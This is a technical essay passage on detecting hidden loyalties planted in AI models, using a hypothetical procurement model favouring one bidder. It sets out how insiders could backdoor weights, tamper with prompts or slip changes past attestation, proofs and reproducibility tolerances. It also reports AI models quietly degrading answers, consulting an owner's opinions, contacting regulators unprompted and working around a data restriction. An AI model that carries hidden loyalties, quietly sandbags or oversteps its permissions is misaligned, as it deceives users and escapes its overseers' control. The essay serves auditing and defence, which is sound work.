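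The threat of liability applies most clearly to a chief executive, who would be approving a statement he or she knew to be false. The threat has also grown as AI companies have turned to public investors. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that by late October 2026 Anthropic had filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which a company must do before selling shares to the public. Under US law, investors can recover losses from the issuing company over a material misstatement in such a filing, even if the company made it innocently. But they would have to find a statement about the model's allegiance in the filing and show that it mattered to the share price. A bias towards one bidder in local procurement might never affect the price.

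An executive can also authorise the work and give an innocent reason for it. If AI agents do the training, as in the scenario Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, nobody else needs to know.

In that situation the only witness might be a model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, in rare cases of strong conflict between its instructions and its constitution, would report to authorities on its own initiative, and might try to email a company's board or the securities regulator if it suspected fraud. This is not a reliable safeguard. Anthropic measures such reporting as a behaviour of concern and recommends against deploying the model where it has powerful tools and might see evidence of serious wrongdoing. A model already loyal to the executive would presumably stay silent. AI Futures faces the same difficulty when it considers an executive who controls a superintelligence and no longer fears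 the government. It hopes that a well-aligned system would refuse an order to change its own specification, which assumes that nobody has corrupted the system earlier.

The comparison with other industries is less comforting than the essay suggests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly during it, and the fraud lasted for years despite strict liability and a large engineering staff. It began to come to light after outside researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road. The law then punished the company severely, but that depended on someone measuring the emissions.

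### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Two months after xAI published Grok's system prompt, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched the social network X for Elon Musk's posts before giving its view on a contested subject, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The system prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, but no instruction to consult Musk.

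xAI described the behaviour as a fault in a statement on 15 July 2025. By its account, Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion of its own, but it knew that xAI had built it, and so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. That would make this a case of missed training. It is a plausible account, because a model can pick up from ordinary text the idea that an employee should know the boss's views.

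The behaviour is also roughly what a crude loyalty to Musk would look like. Publishing the prompt was useful because it let outsiders rule out an explicit instruction in that text as the cause. But they could not use the prompt to tell whether the behaviour was trained in by accident or deliberately, because either way it would lie in the weights.

xAI responded with the prompt instruction about Musk's stated beliefs, which covers the tendency without removing it from the weights. A customer who reached the same model through a different prompt, without the new line, might still have met the old behaviour.

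### Claude Fable 5's silent safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to a passage in which the company said it would limit Claude's effectiveness, without telling the user, on requests to help develop frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing specialised chips. By contrast, when Fable 5's safeguards detected a request about biology or cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over and the user received a notice.

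According to the card, Anthropic could modify the prompt, use steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it runs), or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which usually means switching on an adapter. None of these requires changing the main weights file.

Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An outsider who sampled 1,000 requests at random would have had a 74% chance of finding no affected requests (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Anyone who did find one would have seen only a mediocre answer.

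Critics disagreed about the motive. Anthropic said it was worried about accelerating other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* saw the measure as more about protecting the company's competitive position, and called a model that silently becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned AI". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, wrote that Anthropic might have had a bit of both motives. He considered both legitimate but called the original measure a serious mistake.

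According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the measure was also plausibly contrary to Anthropic's constitution, which says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The constitution could still have accurately described how Anthropic trained the model. The company trained Claude to be open about its shortcomings, then built a system around it that worked against that openness.

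Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company apologised and told *Wired* it had made the wrong tradeoff. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, whereas it could target an invisible one narrowly and ship it quickly. It would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 or, for outside developers, return them with a reason for the refusal.

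Since Anthropic had disclosed the measure, Fable 5 did not have a hidden loyalty as researchers define it. The episode is good evidence that disclosure works, because one passage in a very long document led to a change of policy in two days. But the critics learned of the practice only because Anthropic chose to describe it. Forethought points out that a developer could use the same mechanism to make a model favour a particular company or government whenever a classifier detected a sensitive question, and could aim it at one political party or even one person. Once developers had built the mechanism, governments could also press them to use it for the governments' own purposes.

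When Anthropic changed the safeguard, it also revised the system card. The current version's changelog records the revision, but the card no longer includes the original description of the safeguard, which can now be found mainly in quotations by critics. A buyer who relies on such documents should keep dated copies.

### Asking for evidence of adherence

A specification states only how a model is intended to behave, so a reader can reasonably ask how well the model meets it. Chan proposes that developers report this regularly. Each system card would give a test result for every behaviour in the specification, or explain why there is none. Developers would also publish results from real use after release and keep a public collection of significant violations, each with an account of the investigation and what changed afterwards.

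Anthropic already does some of this. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its researchers picked 40 areas in which the constitution gives more specific guidance than a generally well-behaved model would follow by default. Another Claude model, Opus 4.7, then invented situations that forced a choice between the constitution and that default, which produced about 1,000 conversations. Opus 4.7 scored each conversation from −3 (clear violation) to +3 (complete alignment) on 15 dimensions, including honesty and "principal hierarchy" (how the model weighs conflicting instructions from Anthropic, operators and users). Of the five Claude models tested, Mythos 5 was best or statistically tied for best on every dimension.

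Anthropic acknowledges that the conversations are synthetic, that the dimensions do not cover the whole constitution, and that a grader may favour a model that reasons as it does. The tests are also limited as a check for hidden loyalties, because the researchers drew the test areas from the constitution and so looked for trouble where it gives guidance. The principal hierarchy dimension, for example, concerns the principals that Anthropic acknowledges. A broader audit in the same system card measures "self-serving bias", which covers unprompted favouritism towards the model itself or its developer. That comes closer to testing for hidden loyalties, but a version of Tern that favoured Orrin, a third party, could do well on both measures.

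The main audit also tested the bare model, without the safeguards and model-switching that the public would get in Fable 5. Anthropic ran a smaller check with the safeguards in place, but it covered only attempts at misuse, and in over half of those conversations the system sent some requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, yet on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, because a safeguard sent about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8. An adherence score for the weights is therefore incomplete evidence about the product.

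Anthropic has continued to report how well its models follow its constitution. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported better adherence than the model's predecessor, and its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reported particularly high adherence. The company has also started to publish reports on behaviour between releases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, among other things, Claude wrongly submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request. Such reports are most useful to an investigator for showing how often, and in what ways, honest training goes wrong, because a pattern that consistently benefits the same party then stands out.

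Chan acknowledges that companies may misreport their results and that readers may not know whether 98% adherence is meaningfully better than 95%. Pressure to score well could also lead developers to write vaguer specifications or leave out the difficult parts. Chan also notes that a published specification is unlikely to disclose a secret loyalty, so adherence to it cannot guarantee that the model has none. A secretly loyal Tern could obey every published rule and still act on its loyalty whenever two bids were close enough for either choice to be defensible.

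### Specifications for the whole system

To address the gap that Fable 5 exposed, Forethought suggests that a company could declare that its specification applies to every deployed product as strictly as to the model inside it, or publish a separate "system spec" describing how the whole system behaves. The company could also pledge to disclose prominently any measure that degrades or alters answers only under certain conditions. An employee who saw a hidden measure would then have a clear breach to report.

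A system specification for Tern would be worth requesting. It could list each condition under which Corvane changes the prompt, applies an adapter, steers the model or passes the request to another model, and state what the user is told each time. The buyer could make this list a term of the contract. The undisclosed instruction in Case A would contradict the list. If management had ordered the instruction, the company would have made a false statement. If a lone insider had added it, Corvane's staff would at least have an exact description to check the live system against.

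The document would help less with loyalties inside the weights. Corvane could describe every component around Tern correctly, and the model itself could still carry out the favouritism because of the undeclared training in Case C or the poisoned data in Case D. Forethought calls the protection pledges offer "rather weak" and expects third-party verification to replace them. One form of verification is attestation, a signed statement, usually made by hardware, of which code and files a machine is running.

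Chan argues that businesses that build products on other companies' models should consider writing specifications too, because they know their own field and can settle questions that a general developer leaves open. If Corvane had built Tern on another company's model, a public body would need a system specification from each company, because either could add a rule about Orrin without the other knowing.

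## Checking which weights and prompt are being served

An outsider can check a live service by comparing the list of files that evaluators approved with the list of files loaded on the machine that serves customers. The second list is hard to trust when the company, or an insider, controls the machine.

Both lists consist of hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the file is a one-line prompt or a terabyte of weights, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing a terabyte takes about eight minutes, and the company only has to do it when it loads the file.

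### From the approved file to the running model

For Tern, the procedure would go like this:

1. The evaluators hash the weights file they tested and put the hash in their report.
2. Corvane signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that Corvane vouched for this file.
3. Corvane enters the signed hash in a public append-only log, where readers can detect any later change or deletion.
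4. Corvane's server loads the weights in a trusted execution environment, protected hardware whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to alter.
5. The hardware signs a report of what it loaded. This report is the attestation.
6. Before sending any bids, the public body's software checks the hardware's signature and compares the reported hash with the log and the evaluators' report.

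A prototype in *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) automates the parts that need no special hardware. It hashes a newly fine-tuned model, signs the hash with the open-source system Sigstore, and logs it with the model's version, a dataset identifier and the training time. Before loading the model file, the serving software checks the file against this record and stops if anything doesn't match. But an insider who controls an ordinary server could delete that check.

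Protected hardware makes this harder. It encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them, which, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, protects code and data even if someone has compromised the operating system. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation as

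σ = Sign(sk, Hash(code), nonce)

where sk is a secret key held in the hardware and the nonce is a random number that the customer picks for this one check. The nonce stops Corvane from replaying an old report. The customer verifies σ with a public key that traces back to the chip maker.

This formula covers the server's code, but Tern's allegiance may lie in its weights, which Corvane keeps secret. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a way to verify a hash of the weights without revealing them. Corvane publishes the source code of its serving software, so outsiders can build the program and compute its expected hash. When the program starts, it hashes the secret weights and puts the result in the attestation. The public body can trust the weights' hash because it can inspect the code that computed it.

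At the last step, the public body's software should accept only the hash in the evaluators' report, or require the evaluators' signature as well as Corvane's, because an insider with access to Corvane's signing key could sign a substitute and log it. The log must be public because Corvane could otherwise show different lists to a regulator and a customer.

Evaluators also have to test the file that is actually served. Companies often compress weights to 8 or 4 bits per number to make a model cheaper to run, and the compressed file has a different hash from the original. If Corvane serves several versions on different hardware, each version needs its own log entry, and Corvane should either have each one evaluated or let an auditor repeat its conversion from the original.

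### Measuring the prompt and everything else

Suppose Corvane publishes Tern's prompt as a template: "You are Tern, assisting {customer}. Background on the suppliers: {notes}." An insider can leave the template untouched and write "Orrin has an outstanding delivery record" in the notes. The template's hash still matches the log, but the model receives text that acts as an instruction to favour Orrin.

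The server therefore has to hash the fully rendered prompt, meaning the exact sequence of tokens that reaches the model once the software has filled in every blank. This text differs from one request to the next, so it can't go in the log in advance. Instead, the server can sign a receipt for each reply:

receipt = Sign(k, Hash(manifest), Hash(rendered input), Hash(reply), nonce)

Here k is a key created inside the protected environment, and the manifest is a logged list of everything that stays fixed between requests. If the template is public and the customer knows what belongs in the blanks, the customer can render the prompt and check the hash. If the prompt is confidential, Corvane can publish a commitment, a fingerprint that binds the company to text it has not yet revealed. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI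 Pipelines*, a commitment must reveal nothing about the text, and nobody must be able to pass off a different text as the original later. A plain hash of a short prompt could reveal the text, because a reader could try likely wordings until one matched. Hashing the prompt together with a secret random number prevents this.

The manifest has to list every adapter, filter and steering vector, the conditions for applying the steering vectors, the settings for choosing the next token, and every other model the system may pass requests to. Anthropic's silent safeguards for Claude Fable 5, for example, could have operated without changing the hash of the main weights. The measured software must also refuse any component that the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise, a server could pass attestation and still load an adapter, sent by an employee, that makes the model loyal to anyone.

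*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a single commitment that covers a model's weights, number formats, hidden prompts, templates, injected text and sampling rule. It also processes text from different sources separately, so that nobody can use a blank in the template to imitate the markers that open the operator's instructions. The commitment does not cover external classifiers or models that summarise the main model's reasoning, so a provider would have to commit to those separately. A customer should ask for these commitments too, because a filter that blocks criticism of Orrin can distort a comparison as much as a line in the prompt.

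Imamura explains that the basic measurement of a protected virtual machine covers its state at launch, so an insider could start the approved system and add something afterwards. Linux can extend the record beyond launch by hashing files as programs open them and adding each hash to a protected register.

A customer who buys through a reseller has to check the reseller too. *AEX* (2026) proposes a signed link between each request and its output that distinguishes rewriting the customer has accepted from unauthorised changes. This would help locate a change, but Song objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party that might be cheating. The objection is much weaker if attested software holds the signing key.

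### Cases A and B under these checks

In Case A, an insider adds a few lines about Orrin to the text Tern receives. If they edit the template, its hash no longer matches the log and the public body's software refuses to connect. If they put the lines in one of the template's blanks, the receipt contains a hash that the public body cannot reproduce. The insider could still have the new wording approved and logged as an official version. If the prompt is confidential, the hash would show outsiders that the text had changed, but they would not know how unless an auditor read it.

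In Case B, the insider swaps the weights after evaluation. The server hashes the substitute, the attestation shows the wrong value, and the customer's software stops. The insider could alter the server to report the old hash, but then the hash of the server's code would change. The insider would have a better chance by leaving the attested machines alone and sending some customers to an unattested one. Only customers whose own software checks the attestation in every session are protected from this, so a regulator's successful check does little to protect a town council that never checks attestations itself.

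Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to some current machines can extract their attestation keys and forge reports. Intel and AMD have replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. Customers therefore have to consider who can touch the hardware. Imamura, writing about machines that issue audit certificates, recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat, such as a cloud provider with tightly guarded data centres. The same reasoning suggests that Corvane should not run Tern on machines in its own building.

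### Services and standards already available

Companies have built most of these systems to keep customers' data private, and the systems identify the model only if the measurements include the weights. For Private Cloud Compute, which has handled some AI requests from iPhones since 2024, Apple records measurements of its server software in a public log. A phone sends data only to machines whose attestation matches an entry in the log.

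Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a similar check for business customers. The measurements cover the firmware, the core of the operating system and the software that runs the model, and a policy restricts what else can run. The graphics processor, where most of a large model's computation happens, has its own attestation. The client verifies the deployment before sending anything and encrypts its requests with keys generated inside the protected environment. If the attestation also covers those keys, nobody can show the client a valid report from one machine while answering from another.

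A smaller company can rent the hardware. Google Cloud offers protected machines with NVIDIA graphics processors, and one customer, Vertebrae, says it chose them because it needed signed attestation of both the main processor and the graphics processor. According to Imamura, protected hardware adds a constant-factor overhead for measures such as memory encryption, plus the overhead of attestation itself, so the overhead does not grow with the complexity of the computation.

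Buyers should ask what an advertised attestation covers. Phala's *claude opus 4.8*, a page in a catalogue of private AI services, lists the model with attestation from Intel's TDX technology. An attested program that only forwards requests to a model elsewhere could truthfully carry the same label, so the label alone does not establish that anyone measured Claude's weights.

Developers have their own reasons to adopt protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats protecting the model and protecting the customer's data as two halves of the problem. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that weights are harder to steal if the system decrypts them only inside the protected environment. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* has the developer encrypt and sign the weights before distributing them, and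 recommends mutual attestation. *OpenPcc* (2026) offers an open design for commodity hardware. A developer that already uses such a system to prevent theft could report a hash of the weights to its customers with little extra work.

Standards for signing models are also emerging. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs a list of hashes covering all the files in a model. A company that downloads an open model can use the signature to confirm that it has the publisher's copy. Signing does not show what a remote service loads, so customers still need attestation to check that.

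### Comparing and rerunning outputs

A customer can also test a service without special hardware. In a statistical test, an auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. This works well if the company has switched to a much smaller model, which will phrase many answers differently. But Song notes that visible text does not reveal rare substitutions.

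A hidden loyalty makes the test even harder, because the substitute can behave like the approved model on almost every prompt. If the two versions respond differently to one prompt in 10,000, an auditor who sends 10,000 random prompts has a 63% chance of hitting at least one that differs. The auditor must then notice a single odd answer among answers that already vary randomly.

Rerunning a sample of past replies is a more sensitive check, but it takes more access. The auditor needs the approved weights, the complete prompt and the random seed the server used to choose tokens. Suppose the substitute Tern changed the winner in 20 of 10,000 comparisons in a month. An auditor who reran 1,000 of the 10,000, chosen at random, would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20.

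Some methods also compare the numbers a model computes internally. In one called TOPLOC, the server records a compact fingerprint of these numbers, which an auditor with the weights can check. Different weights generally produce different internal numbers even when the answer is the same, so the method could expose a substitute on a question that has nothing to do with Orrin. However, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the numbers also vary slightly with the software, the order of additions and the number of requests a machine handles together. The auditor must therefore allow for small differences, and a substitute whose weights were adjusted only very lightly might fall within that allowance.

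Song points out that customers of a closed service have neither the weights nor the seed. Rerunning is therefore mainly for regulators and auditors with special access. Another approach is to have several providers run the same model and resolve any disagreement by recomputing the disputed step. This requires only one honest provider, but Corvane is the only company that has Tern, so no other provider can run it.

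### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about its inputs. Corvane would publish a commitment to Tern's weights, then attach to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. The public body could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works. The prover rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. Matrix multiplications become very large sums, and functions that are hard to express as arithmetic become lookups in a fixed table. To check a sum of 2ⁿ terms, the verifier sends n random challenges, and the prover must answer each consistently. A sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 challenges, and a prover who started from a false total would almost certainly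 fail one of the checks.

Producing a proof takes much more computation than checking one, although the amount needed has fallen quickly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve in November. It is meant to detect, for example, a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, or an attacker who tampers with the reply. The table compares FlashProve with other systems, but the developers measured them on different hardware and at different lengths, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

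| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **zkLLM** | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | Yes | One pass over a text |
| **FlashProve** | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 70–95 times ordinary inference | 18.8 MB | Yes | One token, by default |
| **Sable** | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 41–50 times ordinary inference | 134.8 MiB | No | A whole reply |
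| **FlashProve-Next** | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | 8 MiB | By design | Random samples of a whole reply |

Pogorelec (2026) reports the overhead for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A 70-fold overhead would be ruinous for a chatbot with millions of users, but less so for a public body with a few important decisions. Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If Tern were about the size of Qwen2.5-32B, proving 10,000 bid comparisons a month would cost $640.

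Sable would also suit Corvane badly because each proof leaks a little information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, and Corvane would reach that number in less than two months at 10,000 proofs a month. Corvane would also have to serve a whole-number version of its model. In Solberg's test, a whole-number version's top choice of token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions, although two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard benchmarks. Evaluators would need to examine Corvane's whole-number version, since customers would be using it.

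FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg notes that by default a proof checks only the most likely next token after a given text. The public body might ask for a proof of the token that names the winning bidder. If a disloyal substitute model had written the argument for Orrin that came before that token, the approved model could well name Orrin too, because it would be continuing the same argument. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

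At FlashProve-Next's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these limits to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, which usually affects most of the calculation. Someone who wants to favour Orrin may need to change only one word. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving about 6.6 times as much work. It would still allow a single changed word in a long reply.

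In a faster method, the server commits to its internal calculations and reveals only a few, which the verifier picks at random. For the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a zkLLM proof. The method assumes that models which behave differently leave clearly different internal traces. That assumption is reasonable for two unrelated models, but less certain for an approved Tern and a copy retrained to behave differently only when Orrin bids.

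The software also needs an audit. Xia and colleagues found that the version of zkLLM they tested did not tie the weights' values to the claim it proved, so a proof still passed after they changed only the weights. A customer relying on that program could have received a proof that passed in Case B.

### Why Cases C and D pass

Case C passes all of these checks because the evaluators' report already contains the hash of the altered weights. The attestation matches, a rerun gives the same replies, and the proof of inference is valid. Case D passes in the same way.

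A hash identifies a set of weights but does not show how the model behaves. Imamura recalls the old observation that a program's hash is "just an identifier, not a semantic guarantee". Proofs of inference have the same limit. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider could commit to weights that make a large model do no more than a much smaller one, and the proof would still verify because the provider used those weights. Only a proof of training could verify how the weights were produced.

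Imamura proposes attaching information about behaviour to the hash. An auditing program would run inside a trusted execution environment, test the secret weights and sign the results together with the weights' hash. A customer could then learn that the model now answering had achieved a particular score, even though nobody outside Corvane had seen the weights. So far Imamura has demonstrated the idea only with a security scanner and a short computer program. A developer could run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, so a buyer should specify the test in advance. For Tern, the test would have to include a close contest in which Orrin is one of the bidders. Even then, a good score would not reveal any training that Corvane had not declared.

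## Making a training run repeatable enough to check

To catch undeclared training like that in Case C, an auditor needs evidence of how Tern's weights were produced. The most direct method would be to repeat the declared run and compare the result with Corvane's weights file. Programmers already do this for ordinary software with reproducible builds, in which an outsider compiles the published source code and checks that the result matches the distributed program bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes the same practice for AI models, but points out that even a developer who releases all the code, data and settings cannot ensure that someone else will get identical weights.

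Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering. A mismatch might mean that an insider added training on Orrin's behalf, or only that Corvane's machines summed numbers in a different order.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers usually do a model's arithmetic in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. A 32-bit number has 24 binary digits of precision. Around 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so the computer has to round 99,999,999 to 100,000,000. The order of additions then matters:

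(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, the computer adds 1 to a number so large that rounding removes the 1. Rounding errors in training are usually far smaller, but there are a great many of them.

A graphics processor does thousands of additions at once. Different parts of the chip each compute a share of the gradient, and in the fastest method each part adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the finishing order varies from run to run, so the last digits of the total vary too. Another type of chip may also divide a long sum differently, or round twice instead of once when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that Apple's graphics processors replace numbers extremely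 close to zero with zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default.

Developers can largely control these effects. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that finished models gave identical bits on repeated runs when the researchers fixed the chip model, the software, the number format and how they split the model across chips. Some models with weights compressed to whole numbers were exceptions.

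In training, a tiny difference carries over into the next step. Suppose two runs differ by δ in one weight. After one more step the difference is approximately

δ(new) ≈ (1 − η · h) · δ + r

where η is the step size, h is how fast the gradient changes as the weight changes, and r is the new rounding difference. If h is negative, as it can be in a large network, the difference grows. At only 0.1% per step it would be about 480 million times larger after 20,000 steps. Real runs don't diverge so steadily, but they do diverge. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained two small models on three types of NVIDIA chip, with the same software, seed and deterministic settings, and the weights moved further apart as training went on. They note that such models can have similar overall accuracy and still make very different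 individual predictions. Two honest copies of Tern might therefore choose different winners in a close contest.

### Seeds, data order and broken machines

A training program uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. It generates them from a seed, a starting number that should determine the whole sequence. But generators on different chips produce different sequences from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this problem by computing each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

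The order of the data can also depend on the number of machines, because conventional software divides the documents among them. For their model, Donaghy and colleagues fixed a single sequence of text before assigning pieces of it to machines, so they could change the number of machines without changing the order.

Hardware failures are harder to plan for. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes. If every machine stopped for each repair, only 44% of the time would go into training. Their system lets the healthy machines continue, which raises the figure to 80%, but the amount of data in each step then depends on which machines are working. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar system, with interruptions several times an hour. To repeat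 such a run exactly, an auditor would need a log of which machines contributed to each step.

Some faulty chips return wrong numbers without reporting an error. Google recomputed about 0.25% of Gemini 2.5's training steps because some measurement looked suspicious, and confirmed corruption in 6% of those, or about 15 steps in every 100,000. If an honest company misses such an error, no correct rerun will match the original, and an auditor could wrongly accuse the company. An insider who caused a mismatch could also blame it on a faulty chip. Auditors should therefore give more weight to faults that the company logged when they happened than to faults it discovers after a failed audit.

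Developers already have their own reasons to make training repeatable. Meta's engineers run identical training on single machines and compare the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) to find the machines that make mistakes. ByteDance does something similar, although *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) acknowledges that this adds significant overhead.

### When the model writes its own training data

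Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to repeat because the model learns from answers it has just written. A rounding difference between two runs can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. From that point, the two runs train the model on different text.

Developers also tend to use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that the two programs can assign substantially different probabilities to the same tokens, and offers a method that makes those probabilities identical bit for bit.

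If the model used software tools, a rerun also needs the files and programs it worked with. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek has kept this material on separate machines from the graphics processors since its V4.1 model. An auditor who obtained only the graphics processors' records would not have it.

A practical solution is to save every answer with its score, treat them as ordinary training data and rerun only the weight updates. The auditor must separately check that the model at that stage could plausibly have written those answers, and that the scores are genuine. Otherwise, an insider could substitute answers that favour Orrin and the rerun would still match.

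### What repeatability costs

The simplest remedy is to make the machine add numbers in a fixed order. This slows it down because some parts of the chip must wait for others. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work in FlashAttention-3, widely used software for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. In their version, different parts of the chip add to different totals at any moment, which made the gradient calculation up to 1.28 times as fast as the existing fixed-order version. They expect only a small loss in matrix multiplication, the other large part of the work, when each step processes a lot of data. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that matrix software rewritten for serving models lost about 20% of its speed.

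DeepSeek has made all the main calculations in its V4 models deterministic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that each part of the chip writes its share of the attention gradient to its own area of memory, and the software then adds the shares in a fixed order. The company wanted this mainly for debugging and for consistency between training stages. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *Indexing the Unreadable* (2026), so deterministic training is feasible for very large models. However, an auditor using a different type of chip could still get results that are not identical bit for bit.

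Srivastava and colleagues address that problem by recording rounding decisions. The trainer computes each layer's output in 64 bits and rounds it to 32. Two chips' 64-bit results normally differ only in the last digits, so both usually round to the same number. They can round differently when the value is almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's chip might compute 2.5000001 and round up to 3, while the auditor's computes 2.4999999 and rounds down to 2. The trainer therefore records that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too.

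Fine-tuning the small 2019 language model GPT-2 this way produced about 20 megabytes of records per 512-token step, of which the auditor needed only about 20 entries. At that rate, training on 400 billion tokens would produce about 16 petabytes of records, even for such a small model. A dishonest trainer could also choose the recorded roundings to suit themselves. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not let the trainer insert a backdoor of their choice, because every result the trainer could reach this way still comes from training on the declared data. They leave open exactly what a trainer could gain.

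OPEN-1B, a model from the company Gensyn, goes further. Its software uses the same order of additions, rounding rules, random numbers and treatment of tiny values on every supported chip. Gensyn trained the model on 48 graphics processors, but anyone can replay a step on a single ordinary machine, which does the work of each processor in turn and combines the results in the original order. Training this way was expensive, so Gensyn used only a tenth as much training data as Ai2 used for its similar OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B scored 50.1 on a set of ten tasks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

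| Method | Where the bits should match | Reported cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed order in FlashAttention-3** | Repeated runs on the same hardware | Up to 37.9% lower speed in attention's gradient calculation, before the improvements by Qiang and colleagues | Tested as a component |
| **DeepSeek-V4** | Repeated runs on the same hardware | "Minimal performance overhead" | 1.6 trillion parameters |
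| **Recorded rounding decisions** | Three types of NVIDIA chip | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, 1.3–1.7 times for the auditor, plus storage | 117 million parameters |
| **OPEN-1B** | NVIDIA and Apple graphics processors, ordinary processors | About 5 times optimised training | 1.6 billion parameters |

### What an insider could hide in a tolerance

If a run is reproducible bit for bit, the auditor only has to compare hashes of the weights, because changing even one training document almost certainly changes the hash. A developer who can't offer this may ask the auditor to accept weights within an agreed distance ε of the recorded ones. This lets the developer use ordinary software and the auditor use different chips, but an insider could tamper with the run undetected if the weights stay within ε.

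OPEN-1B's checkpoints, saved every 100 steps, divide its run into about 800 stretches. Suppose Tern's run were divided the same way, and an auditor reran each stretch from Corvane's recorded checkpoint, accepting an error of up to ε at the end. Accidental errors point in many directions and partly cancel, so they would add up to roughly √800 · ε, or 28ε. An insider who pushed the weights in the same direction every time could move them by 800ε without failing a check. The auditor could look for this by averaging the errors across stretches, since accidental ones should largely cancel. But instilling a loyalty may not require moving the weights that far.

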